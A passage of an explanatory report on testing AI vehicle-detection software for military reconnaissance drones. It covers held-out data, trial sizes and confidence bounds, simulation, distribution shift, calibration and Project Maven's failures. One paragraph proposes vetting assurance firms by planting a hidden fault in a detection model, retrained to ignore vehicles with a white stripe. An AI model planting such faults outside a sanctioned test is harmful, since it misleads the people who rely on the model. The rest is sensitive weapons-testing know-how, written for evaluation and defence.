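Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to sharing test reports, because an ally may reasonably worry about where copies end up. But a government can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies. Smaller armies have also lost easy access to the American testing office's public reports.

Commercial confidentiality is often harder to get around, because the supplier may own the results or forbid the customer to share them. Established companies can also keep early failures private. One of Resilience Media's sources said that a large defence contractor might have had the same problems as Stark, but in its own private test centre. A buyer who compares public records could therefore prefer the company that does the least testing in public.

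Even allies who share everything may fight differently. Stark's spokesperson told Militarnyi that its system in Ukraine uses one drone to find the target and a separate munition to strike it, and that the British and German versions were being adapted to other needs. Combat results from Ukraine would be only partial evidence about the German version. The invented army has the same problem with terrain, since an ally's trial on open farmland would fill little of the gap in its evidence about forests.

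An ally may also have a stake in the result. Germany was about to buy from two German companies when its top general announced the 90 per cent figure. The figure may be correct, but another army should ask for the counts behind it, as it would ask a supplier.

### Hiring an assurance firm

An army can also pay an outside company to test a system or review the supplier's evidence. In Britain, which has one of the larger markets for this, the government's technology department counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, of which only 84 specialised in it. Many of the rest are consultancies and AI developers. There is no established professional qualification for these testers, so a buyer can't judge a firm by its certificates.

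An army could test firms that bid to evaluate its AI by giving them a model with a known fault. For example, its engineers could retrain a published object-detection model to ignore vehicles with a white stripe, then ask each bidder to find out what is wrong with it. A firm that doesn't mention the stripe has failed, however polished its report. The exercise might take the engineers a week or two, and they could reuse the idea with a different fault for the next contract.

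The army should hire the testing firm itself, so that the drone company can't choose what the firm tests or who sees the results. The firm should also disclose any other work it does for the drone company. Few outside firms will have staff with security clearance and experience of armoured vehicles, so they will probably be most useful for testing the model, and the army should design the field trial itself.

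### Practices that rivals could agree on

In December 2024, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing military AI after nearly two years of unofficial talks. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the 22 practices they agreed on. Under these practices, test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment. Before a system moves to a new setting, testers should have a rigorous process for finding and fixing the hazards. States should also share lessons and publish parts of their testing process.

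It is encouraging that experts from rival powers agreed on this much. A ministry with no AI test policy could use their list as a first set of questions for a supplier. But the summary contains no error rates or sample sizes and, like the British directive, no pass marks. The experts did not represent any government, and they left enforcement for governments to consider. Small militaries most need a rule for when one state should accept another's test, and the summary does not include one.

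The experts also recommended caution and pauses until states have more experience with military AI. Germany's contracts for attack drones are hard to reconcile with that advice, because they let development, testing and preparation for service partly overlap. An army that expects a war soon may accept the overlap, but it should then rely more on its right to end the contract.

### Asking a neighbour

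Suppose a northern neighbour has flown the invented drone for a whole winter and classified its report. The army may not need the report. It could send the neighbour its definitions of a miss and a false alert, and ask only for the software version and the counts of each on bare ground, fresh snow and old snow. This would reveal much less than sharing footage would, and the army could offer the counts from its own trial in return.

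If the neighbour got good results with the same version over similar forest, the unit could make fewer flights over ordinary snow. But the neighbour probably flew over its own tanks, so the opponent's vehicles would stay on the list of gaps.

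## Designing the trial: test data and number of runs

Even if the neighbour shares its counts, the invented army still has to find out how well the software detects the opponent's vehicles. It can run new footage through the software on a computer, or fly the drone over vehicles whose positions only the testers know. Footage costs little to reuse, but live flights are closer to what soldiers will do. The army can afford only a limited number of flights, and it should work out beforehand what it could conclude from that many.

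### Building held-out test data

Held-out test data is data the supplier has never had access to. A model can do well on pictures it was trained on partly because it has memorized them, so its score on those pictures is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones.

A small army can gather most of this material during exercises it would hold anyway, such as when its tanks drive through its own forests in October and February. The test unit has to add a drone with a similar camera and a satellite-positioning logger for each vehicle. It should film in several places and in every season the army expects to fight in, because a hundred clips of one clearing are hardly more useful than ten. Perhaps half the footage should contain only tractors, timber lorries, boulders and sheds, so that the unit can count false alerts.

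The opponent's vehicles are harder to find. An ally may have captured some, and museums sometimes own one that still runs. A British trial of AI drones at Upavon in Wiltshire used an Eastern Bloc OT-90 armoured vehicle alongside British ones, according to Savage's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial*. Even one such vehicle is worth having, though it will look wrong in infrared images if its engine is cold.

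Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, has built a large image library this way. Defence Online (2022) reported that its staff drove armoured vehicles among civilian vehicles and buildings. According to Army Technology, they used five areas of a range on Salisbury Plain, and companies including Lockheed Martin, Thales and MBDA recorded the data. Janes described another exercise in which soldiers left their vehicles first in an orderly unit and then in deliberate disorder, to widen the sample. The invented army's crews could likewise park badly, leave hatches open and hang washing on the gun barrels.

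The ministry offers the Salisbury Plain library to suppliers to train their software, which should improve the products but means that nobody can use the library as held-out data. The invented army should lock away part of its footage before anyone outside sees any of it. It should divide the footage by place and day, because neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical.

Two people should label every clip separately, and a third should settle their disagreements. If a clip library shows 100 vehicles and the software finds 80, its true score is 80 per cent. But if a single labeller overlooks ten well-hidden vehicles that the software also missed, the score rises to 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. The position loggers help to catch such mistakes. Automatic labelling is riskier for test data than for training data, because the labelling model may overlook the same vehicles as the model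 under test. Australia's defence scientists have asked a contractor to investigate automatic labelling for data that will be used in both training and testing, according to iTnews' *Defence making data prep moves under 'opaque' AUKUS pillar*.

The unit should run the software on its own computers and give the company only the error rates for each condition. If the company needs to see the failures to fix them, the unit can hand over those clips and remove them from the test set.

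Test results become less reliable as the same data is reused, even if the data stays secret. Suppose the company submits 20 versions of its software, none of which really finds more than 80 per cent of vehicles, and the unit tests each on the same 100 vehicles. If the versions' results vary independently, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one will find 87 or more. Faster retraining makes this problem worse. British soldiers can already adapt a drone-vision system called ANVIL to new targets within 24 hours, according to Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare*. The unit should record every use of the test set, keep one part sealed for the final decision, and replace some of the rest each year.

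### Synthetic images

Synthetic images, such as tanks in snow, can be made with a 3D simulation or a generative model much faster than an army can photograph the real thing. They are attractive because real military datasets are often small and sensitive. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes. Adding many simulated images of military vehicles to a few real ones improved detection. Several studies found that variety in the images mattered more than realism, and even a small number of real images often made a large difference.

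Those findings are about training. Researchers have explored synthetic images much less for testing, but such images let a tester place the same tank in the same clearing and change only the depth of snow, the angle of the sun or the amount of blur. If the software stops marking the tank at ten centimetres of snow, the tester knows where to send the drone. Synthetic images can also show rare scenes that the army could not easily stage.

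A score on synthetic images is misleading if treated as a detection rate. Synthetic images tend to have less fine texture than real ones, and a detector trained on them often does much worse on real video. Infrared is particularly difficult. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) notes that rendering software differs from real sensors in how it models heat, noise and the compression of bright and dark areas. The score may be too low because the images look odd to the software, or far too high if the company trained it with the same rendering program. The invented army can use synthetic images to guess which conditions are worst, then check a sample of those guesses with real video.

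### How many runs a perfect trial needs

For the live trial, a run is one planned pass over one vehicle, and it succeeds if the software draws a box within five seconds. Even if every run succeeds, the army can't conclude that the software finds every vehicle, because a mediocre system could get the same result by chance.

If the software finds each vehicle with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. Software that finds 90 per cent of vehicles has a 4.7 per cent chance of finding 29 in a row. So if the software finds all 29 vehicles in a trial, either its success rate is above 90 per cent or it had a run of luck with less than a one-in-twenty chance. Statisticians say that such a trial shows a success rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

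To show a rate of at least *p* with confidence *C*, the army therefore needs enough runs that *pⁿ* is no greater than 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the rule:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*p*)

The direction of the inequality changes because the logarithm of a number below one is negative.

| Success rate to show, with 95% confidence | Runs needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
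| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If a system completes *n* runs without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), on software that turns plain English into engineering models, reports 604 successes in 604 cases. By this rule of thumb, those results support a claimed success rate of 99.51 per cent, but no higher.

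A trial needs fewer runs if the army accepts less confidence in the result. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, compared with 59 at 95 per cent. But testing for very rare failures would take too many runs at any reasonable level of confidence. The Super Seasprite helicopter, for example, had a standard of one potentially catastrophic failure in a million hours. Showing by flying alone that it met this standard would take about three million hours without a failure, or more than 340 years in the air for one helicopter. For failures that rare, the army has to rely on analysis, backup systems and limits on use.

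### Trials with failures

Most trials of learned software will include failures. If the drone finds 54 of 60 vehicles, the best estimate of its detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 79 to 96 per cent. The army cares mainly about the lower end. If it uses a one-sided bound, which puts all of the 5 per cent risk of error at that end, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the software finds at least 81 per cent of vehicles, just above the contract's 80 per cent threshold. With one more miss, the drone would still have found 88 per cent of the vehicles in the trial, but the lower bound would have fallen below the threshold.

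The company will object that this is strict, and it has a point. A small trial can easily reject good software.

| Passes flown | Misses allowed if the trial is to show 80% | Chance that software which really finds 90% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 23% |
| 30 | 2 | 41% |
| 60 | 6 | 61% |
| 100 | 13 | 88% |

The last column shows the trial's statistical power. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out criteria for judging how well a team tests its AI, including whether the team considers power along with sample size. The army should show the company this table before they sign, since both sides lose if a good drone fails by chance. Requiring only a measured score above 80 per cent would favour the company, because software with a true score slightly below that would pass almost half the time.

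Dividing the runs among several conditions lowers the success rate that the trial can demonstrate for each one. Sixty successes in 60 runs show an overall rate of at least 95 per cent. If the army spread those runs evenly over bare ground, fresh snow, old snow and fog, for example, each condition would have 15 successes in 15 runs. That shows a rate of at least about 82 per cent for each condition. One failure in fog would reduce the minimum for fog to about 72 per cent. An army that wants a separate answer for each condition needs nearly a full trial in each, so it should choose very few conditions.

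### When the arithmetic fails

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the drone's real work. A trial can break both assumptions without anyone noticing.

Runs on the same day share light, haze and crew, so they may not be independent trials. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a reconnaissance rover, warns that repeated frames from one exposure are not necessarily independent either. Flying past one parked tank 59 times would mostly show that the software can find that tank. *LEAF* (2026), a test of robots controlled by AI models, gives each model 40 tasks, each in three variants. When comparing models, it groups the variants by task instead of treating all 120 runs as independent.

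Survey statisticians have a formula for the information lost when results from the same day are correlated. If each day has *m* runs and the correlation between results on the same day is *r*, dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With 20 runs a day and a correlation of only 0.05, 100 runs are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. Spreading the runs over more days helps more than adding runs to the same days. Language models also need repeated runs because they can answer the same question differently each time.

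A trial can also mislead if its mix of conditions differs from the mix in war. Suppose the software finds 95 per cent of vehicles in full view and 75 per cent of those that are half hidden. A trial with equal numbers of each gives 85 per cent, but if four in five vehicles are half hidden in a war, the software will find only 79 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends estimating how often each condition occurs and drawing test cases in those proportions, and notes that existing test cases often don't match them. The army could also reweight its results afterwards, as long as it flew enough passes in the common conditions. No formula can correct for a condition the trial left out, or for an opponent who changes behaviour.

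### Varying several conditions at once

Engineers often like to change one thing at a time. Suppose the army has 100 passes to test how height, concealment and low sun affect the software. It could fly 25 in easy conditions, then 25 with each difficulty on its own. Each comparison would be between 25 easy passes and 25 with one difficulty.

A designed experiment varies height, concealment and sun together. Two settings for each give eight combinations, and the army flies 12 or 13 passes in each, for a total of 100. Half the passes are at the greater height and half at the lower, so the army can compare 50 passes against 50. It can use the same 100 passes to compare the two settings for concealment and for sun. It may also discover difficulties that arise only in combination. For example, low sun may be harmless over open ground but throw shadows across half-hidden vehicles, and the army would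 never fly that combination if it changed one factor at a time.

Because learned software is brittle, the army should use the design to spread its passes across different conditions, and be wary of calculating results for conditions in which it never flew. If there are more than four or five factors, it can fly a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, but it then can't separate some effects from others.

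### Stopping early

An army may want to stop a trial as soon as the answer looks clear. But if it recalculates an ordinary confidence bound after every run and stops the first time the drone clears the threshold, weak software will pass far more often than the intended 5 per cent, because each check gives it another chance to pass by luck.

A sequential test fixes the stopping rule in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War, partly for inspecting military supplies. Suppose the army wants at most a 5 per cent risk of accepting software that finds 80 per cent of vehicles, and a 10 per cent risk of rejecting software that finds 90 per cent. It adds one point for every vehicle found and subtracts six for every miss, accepting the software at 25 points and rejecting it at minus 19. On average, the trial would take about 70 passes for the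 90 per cent software and about 50 for the 80 per cent software. A trial with a fixed number of passes would need a little over 100 for the same risks.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, cites a newer sequential test that reduced the number of trials by up to 32 per cent. Testers can also use slightly wider confidence bounds that remain valid whenever they stop testing, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) does for ordinary software.

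For the drone, stopping early makes more sense after bad results than after good ones. If the software does well in November and the army stops there, it will save money but won't have tested the software in snow.

### Combining simulation with live runs

Simulating scenes costs less than running them live, but the results are biased. The army can correct for this by also running a random sample of the simulated scenes live and using the difference between the two sets of results to adjust the rest.

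Suppose the software finds the vehicle in 92 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. The army recreates 60 of those scenes on the range, and the software finds the vehicle in 54 of the simulated versions but only 49 of the live ones. The simulated rate is therefore about 8 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 84 per cent. The army must choose the 60 scenes at random, because choosing easy ones would make it underestimate the bias. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for robots that handle objects.

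Adding simulations to live tests can save a modest amount of testing. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a digital copy of each. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulations, they matched the precision of a live-only trial that would have needed at least a quarter more effort. The correlation between simulated and live results was 0.72. For a second robot model, the correlation was 0.59 and they saved about a fifth of the live trials. In a third experiment, the correlation was close to zero and the simulations saved nothing. Adding tens of thousands more simulations can't fix this, because the small number of live runs still limits how well the tester can estimate the simulator's bias.

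A winter forest is probably harder to simulate than a table of toy vegetables, so the hypothetical army should run about a dozen pairs before paying for a large simulation.

Replayed footage is more useful in this case because the drone's software draws boxes on video and does not steer. A recording from the same camera therefore gives a new version of the software almost the same task as a live flight. Replay can't show whether an operator would have zoomed in or circled back. It would be much less useful if the software chose the flight path, because a different decision would have led to different footage.

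### A plan for €450,000

The army sets aside €450,000 for the trial, in the middle of its earlier estimate. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten days on the range with ten vehicles and their crews | €180,000 |
| Borrowing and transporting two of the opponent's vehicles | €60,000 |
| Drone crews and position loggers | €50,000 |
| Two people to label every recording | €30,000 |
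| Filming held-out footage in other places and seasons | €50,000 |
| Replay equipment and a small set of simulated scenes | €40,000 |
| Two spare days for bad weather | €40,000 |

The unit first tests the software on the held-out footage. If the software finds only half the vehicles, the army can send it back to the company before moving any tanks for a field trial.

Five of the ten flying days fall before the snow arrives and five between January and March. Each morning and afternoon, the testers draw new positions at random and the crews move all ten vehicles. Four one-hour flights a day pass over five vehicles each, which gives 100 passes over bare ground and 100 over snow. Within each hundred, the unit covers the eight combinations of height, concealment and time of day. The routes also cross empty forest and farmyards.

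To show that it finds at least 80 per cent of vehicles, the software may miss only ten in each hundred passes. The limit would be 13 if the passes were independent, but 20 passes share each day's weather, so the unit treats each hundred as worth about 50 independent ones. Software that really finds 95 per cent, as the company claims, would then pass on both kinds of ground about nine times in ten. Software that finds 90 per cent would pass both only about four times in ten. The contract should therefore specify what follows a narrow failure, perhaps a second block of flights at the company's expense, because if the two sides negotiate this afterwards, whoever dislikes the result will want another try.

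The false-alert limit needs its own calculation, because the unit counts false alerts per hour. At the limit of two per hour, 20 hours of testing would produce 40 false alerts on average for each kind of ground. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than the limit, the unit can accept at most 29 for each kind, and somewhat fewer if they cluster on particular days.

The plan is weakest on the opponent's vehicles, because two vehicles provide only 20 passes over each kind of ground. If the software finds 18 of the 20, the army can be confident only that it finds at least about 72 per cent of such vehicles. The unit should report that figure separately, since the army is buying the drone to find these vehicles. If the unit borrowed three more, it could use the opponent's vehicles for half the passes, but that might cost most of the money for the held-out footage.

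The eleventh miss over either kind of ground decides the result for that ground. If the software's true detection rate is 60 per cent of vehicles, the eleventh miss will probably come on the second day, and the unit can use the remaining days to find out where the software fails. Otherwise, every flight adds to a library of recordings that the unit can use to test the next version in an afternoon.

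### Britain's AI Model Arena

Britain is trying to make the first stage of such testing routine. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The centre built it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, after side-by-side tests for the Royal Navy. Suppliers get feedback, and the best models go forward to procurement teams. The Ministry of Defence expects to test those models more fully before using them.

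In *The AI Model Arena*, Fawcett (2025), writing for Advai, describes a platform where suppliers connect their models through a common interface and every model takes identical tests. Fawcett describes reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as consistent behaviour in unusual ones, and security as consistent behaviour under attack. Advai claims that the platform can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. Advai is selling the platform, so other ministries should wait for figures from a customer before relying on this claim.

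Comparisons are more efficient when models take the same test. Suppose two models look for the same 100 vehicles. Both find 78, only the first finds another 12, only the second finds another 3, and neither finds the last 7. Only the 15 vehicles on which they disagree help show which model is better. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur less than 4 times in 100. Smaller differences are hard to distinguish from chance. In *LEAF*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at the first attempt in 50 per cent of 120 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 47.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

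The top model on a leaderboard of 100 is probably both good and lucky, as is the best of 20 versions of one model. The ministry can correct for this by testing the leaders again on new data, and its latest competition could include such a retest. In September 2026 the ministry invited suppliers to develop computer vision for drones that operate over land in a swarm. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the government announced in June with £100 million, is sponsoring the competition. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the notice on a tender-tracking site, lists the competition's value as £2.5 million.

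The Ministry of Defence's original notice, *UK4 Notice*, sets out three stages. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers were to show how well their models detect military objects. Those who progressed would work with military users and increasingly representative data in the second half of October, before a further evaluation. Selected suppliers are due to continue rapid development in a third stage in early 2027. Working closely with military users should produce better models, but the ministry will need fresh held-out data at each stage, because suppliers learn from the data and feedback they receive.

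No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Other armies would learn much more from the number of test images, the two error rates and how far the top entrants' scores fell on new data than from a list of winners.

The invented army could build a much smaller version with one computer, its held-out footage and a script that counts misses and false alerts. It could compare the company's software with a rival's and with the published model its own engineers trained. A supplier that won't hand over its model could bring it on a locked computer and take the computer away afterwards, but not the footage.

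## Testing in conditions the system has not met before

The invented army plans all its flying days within the drone's operating envelope. In a war, the drone will eventually fly at dusk, through smoke, or over a vehicle that nobody filmed for the trial. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

Snow is the most obvious new condition for the drone, because the company's footage was filmed in summer. Smoke hides part of a vehicle and washes out the rest. A new camera may change the sharpness or colour of the video in ways that a soldier would hardly notice but that could cause a model to make mistakes. The opponent may also use a vehicle that is not in the training data.

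Some changes in conditions do little harm, and it is hard to guess which ones. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) added simulated smoke and dust to drone pictures of people. Smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the pictures by almost the same amount, but one detector found 39 per cent of the people in the heaviest smoke and only 6 per cent in the heaviest dust.

The test unit needs to know how fast the detection rate falls as conditions move away from the envelope, whether the software's stated confidence falls with it, and whether the software stops or hands the job back to the operator safely. Software that finds half as many vehicles in fog but warns the operator may be less dangerous than software that misses fewer vehicles but gives no warning. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists similar checks under reliability but sets no pass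 marks for them.

### The Air Force experiment and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program that recognised missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor used to look for a single missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was then right about 25 per cent of the time, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent.

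Simpson gave these figures in public, but without a sample size. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered performance. Air Force Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson had described an experiment.

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main effort to find objects in military imagery with AI. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times gives the same figures except the last, which it puts at under 30 per cent "in adverse conditions". Both articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither gives the soldiers' accuracy in snow, which was probably lower too. Without that figure,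 nobody can tell how much of the gap was due to the software.

The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson has since explained part of the drop in a podcast interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). She said that Maven had not been adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded. American staff gathered more satellite pictures and got companies such as Microsoft to retrain the models overnight. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book on Maven, reports a similar drop elsewhere. Models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground.

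Some of Maven's errors had causes other than distribution shift. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when the Pentagon first used it in the field, in Somalia. Retraining also had limits, since Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. With thirty drones, the invented army could not expect a supplier to retrain a model for it overnight.

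### How fast performance falls

The American figures are at least two years old and vision models have improved since, but more recent studies still find steep falls in accuracy. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images taken over sandstone and bare soil. It was right 97 per cent of the time on new images of those places, but only 23 per cent of the time among factories, streets and woods. When Shaya trained and tested it with everything around the vehicle blanked out, accuracy in the new places rose to 31 per cent. The network had partly learned to rely on the background, which made it less accurate in new places.

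Shaya also measured the effect of viewing angle. Networks trained at a single angle were 83 to 89 per cent accurate when tested at that angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. The last figure is close to the Air Force's, which makes Simpson's account easier to believe, although the two tests had different sensors and targets.

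Detectors that use thermal cameras also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle detector that the Dutch defence laboratory TNO trained on thermal drone footage from three collections. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, it scored 63 on familiar footage, 51 on a similar new collection and 26 on one filmed from much lower. Some footage is harder regardless of training, so the fairest comparison is with a detector that had also trained on about 1,000 real thermal images from the low-flying collection. That detector scored 52. Unfamiliarity therefore roughly halved the achievable score, and a modest amount of local footage was enough to make up the difference.

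Poor light can be worse than any of these. Vinaykumar and Kamasani digitally darkened low-altitude drone images containing 1,097 people and counted how many people each of three common detectors found.

| Light remaining | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 33% | 42% | 26% | 18% |
| 13% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row corresponds to a dim dusk, not full darkness. Simulated darkness differs from real darkness, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also ran one detector on 300 real night pictures, where it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures showed lit city streets, which were unfamiliar in ways other than the darkness, and there was no daytime comparison.

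The three detectors are almost equal in daylight, but at a third of that light the best finds more than twice as many people as the worst. *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of models that detect landmines, also found that the ranking changed on unfamiliar ground and that larger models did not reliably hold up better. When the army compares the company's software with a rival's, it should therefore include some conditions that neither supplier has prepared for.

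Its fallback, a published model, has the same weakness. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), European defence laboratories and companies tested eight families of published detectors on unreleased military footage from France and snowy Norway. The best scored nearly 30 on an accuracy scale of 0 to 100. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved accuracy on aerial footage but reduced it on footage filmed from the ground. All the Norwegian footage was filmed from the ground, so the study provides little evidence of how well the detectors work over snow from the air.

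### Calibration

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box. A detector is calibrated if those scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the boxes scored at 80 per cent are labelled correctly. To check this, the unit groups the boxes by score and counts the correct ones in each group. These results for the drone are invented.

| Stated confidence | Boxes over bare ground | Correct | Boxes over snow | Correct |
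|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 40 | 24 |
| 70% | 30 | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 100 | 44 |

Over bare ground, calibrated software would get 45, 21 and 10 boxes right in the three groups, and the drone's software is off by one box in two of them. Over snow, calibrated software would get 36, 21 and 15 right, and the drone's software falls short by 12, 9 and 7. The expected calibration error is the sum of the sizes of these gaps divided by the number of boxes, which is 2 percentage points over bare ground and 28 over snow. Average stated confidence falls only from 76 to 72 per cent, while accuracy falls from 76 to 44. An operator who has learned in autumn to trust boxes marked 90 per cent will be misled by four in ten of them in winter.

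Groups this small can differ by several points through luck, so the unit should worry about the 28 and ignore the 2.

The choice of detector also matters. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of detectors for self-driving cars, one model's error rose from 20 points in clear weather to 28 in rain, while models from the YOLO family stayed well calibrated throughout. Engineers can also recalibrate a model by adjusting its scores to fit measured results, but the survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that this is difficult without labelled examples from the new conditions. Recalibration also doesn't help the software detect objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites work on foggy streets in which recalibration improved the scores but fog still made the detector less accurate.

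### Misses and warnings

Calibration covers only the boxes that the software draws. A missed tank has no box and therefore no score, and ordinary detectors do not estimate the probability that a patch of ground is empty, as *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) describes a test of general-purpose detectors on aerial pictures in which 93 per cent of one model's detections were correct, but the model found only 2 per cent of the objects. An operator would have seen no sign of the other 84,000.

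The contract requires the drone to warn the operator when it leaves the envelope, so the unit should record whether the warning was on each time the software missed a vehicle. Suppose the software finds 6 of 20 vehicles at dusk. If the warning was on for 12 of the 14 misses, the operator had reason to search the raw video. If it was on for only 2, the operator probably assumed there was nothing there in the other 12 cases. The unit should also count warnings that appear when the software is working well, because a warning that is always on would pass the first check but wouldn't help the operator decide when to search the video.

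What counts as a safe handover depends on the system. The reconnaissance drone can grey out its boxes and keep sending video. An interceptor that steers itself may have to break off its attack, and its testers need to find out what it does when nobody responds to the warning.

### A procedure for the drone

The unit starts by listing everything that could differ from the trial. Engineers tend to list light and weather, so the unit should also ask tank crews, foresters and anyone who has recently monitored drone video in a war. It then ranks the changes by how often the army will meet them and how much harm they could do. Deliberate interference needs a separate list, because an opponent will look for the conditions in which the system performs worst.

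| Change | How often | Likely harm | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | Every day | Misses without warning | Darken recordings, then fly at sunset |
| Snow lying on the vehicles | Most winter weeks | Misses | Fly the morning after a snowfall |
| Vehicle type absent from training | Probably once in any war | Misses | Withhold one type from the company |
| Smoke | Most days of fighting | Misses and false alerts | Light damp straw upwind of three vehicles |
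| New camera | Every few years | Unknown | Film the same scenes with both cameras |

The army tests the system at dusk first because dusk is common and could affect it severely. A new camera could affect it as severely, but the army will know about the change months ahead and can test the camera then.

The unit can start by darkening, blurring or hazing its held-out footage in steps and running the software on each version. Vinaykumar and Kamasani have published tools for this that run on one consumer graphics card and work with any detector. Before testing, the unit should fix the confidence level at which the software draws a box, because nobody will be able to readjust it for every change of weather in the field. The same setting may still give a different rate of false detections in a new location. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), researchers chose thresholds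 at one location to give 0.5 false detections per picture, and got between 0.64 and 0.86 at locations new to the detector.

**Units can test at the edge of the envelope and just beyond it.** The envelope ends at 300 metres above the forest, so the unit might fly 20 passes each at 280, 330 and 380 metres. If the software finds 17, 15 and 6 vehicles, performance collapses between 330 and 380 metres, and the current limit leaves a small margin. If it finds 17, 7 and 2, the army should lower the limit, because a pilot over hilly ground will sometimes drift above it. Twenty passes at each height will reveal a collapse like this, but not a loss of five percentage points. The flights need not cost much extra, because the unit can make them when heavy snow stops a planned trial, if the drone can still fly safely. The crews and vehicles are already on the range.

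**Withholding whole categories.** Random clips held back from a training collection still show the same vehicles in the same places. To learn how the software handles a new vehicle, the army has to keep every picture of at least one type away from the company. The company should still train on a full set of the other types, because the gap will arise that way in practice and the fuller training can lower accuracy on the missing type. Shaya compared networks that had seen no vehicles at the test angle with networks that had seen three-quarters of the types there. When the nearest images of the missing types were 45 degrees away, accuracy on those types was 22 per cent for the networks that had seen no vehicles at the test angle and 9 per cent for the others. The second group mislabelled nine in ten images of the missing types as vehicles they had seen from that angle. Shaya calls these misidentifications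 confident, but the study counted labels and did not report confidence scores.

After the trial, the army can hand over the withheld category for training and choose another for the next version.

**A live exercise should include surprises.** Someone outside both the unit and the drone programme should pick two or three changes to the exercise and tell neither the crews nor the company. They might borrow a vehicle that is not on anyone's list, or park tanks in a flooded field. The unit should report these results separately and not count them towards the acceptance threshold, because failing the company for conditions the contract did not mention would be unfair.

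### Conditions that nobody lists

The reviewer of Manson's book mentions that Maven struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Such tanks are an obvious sight on a battlefield, but a planner in peacetime could easily have left them out of a test. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, accept that "there will always be unknown unknowns" and ask for documented testing and a clear understanding of a system's limits instead of complete confidence. Surprise exercises help, but the people who design them also work in peacetime and may overlook the same things as the planners. Good results in ten surprise tests give little evidence of how the system will handle an eleventh surprise, because the ten were not a random sample of what a war will bring.

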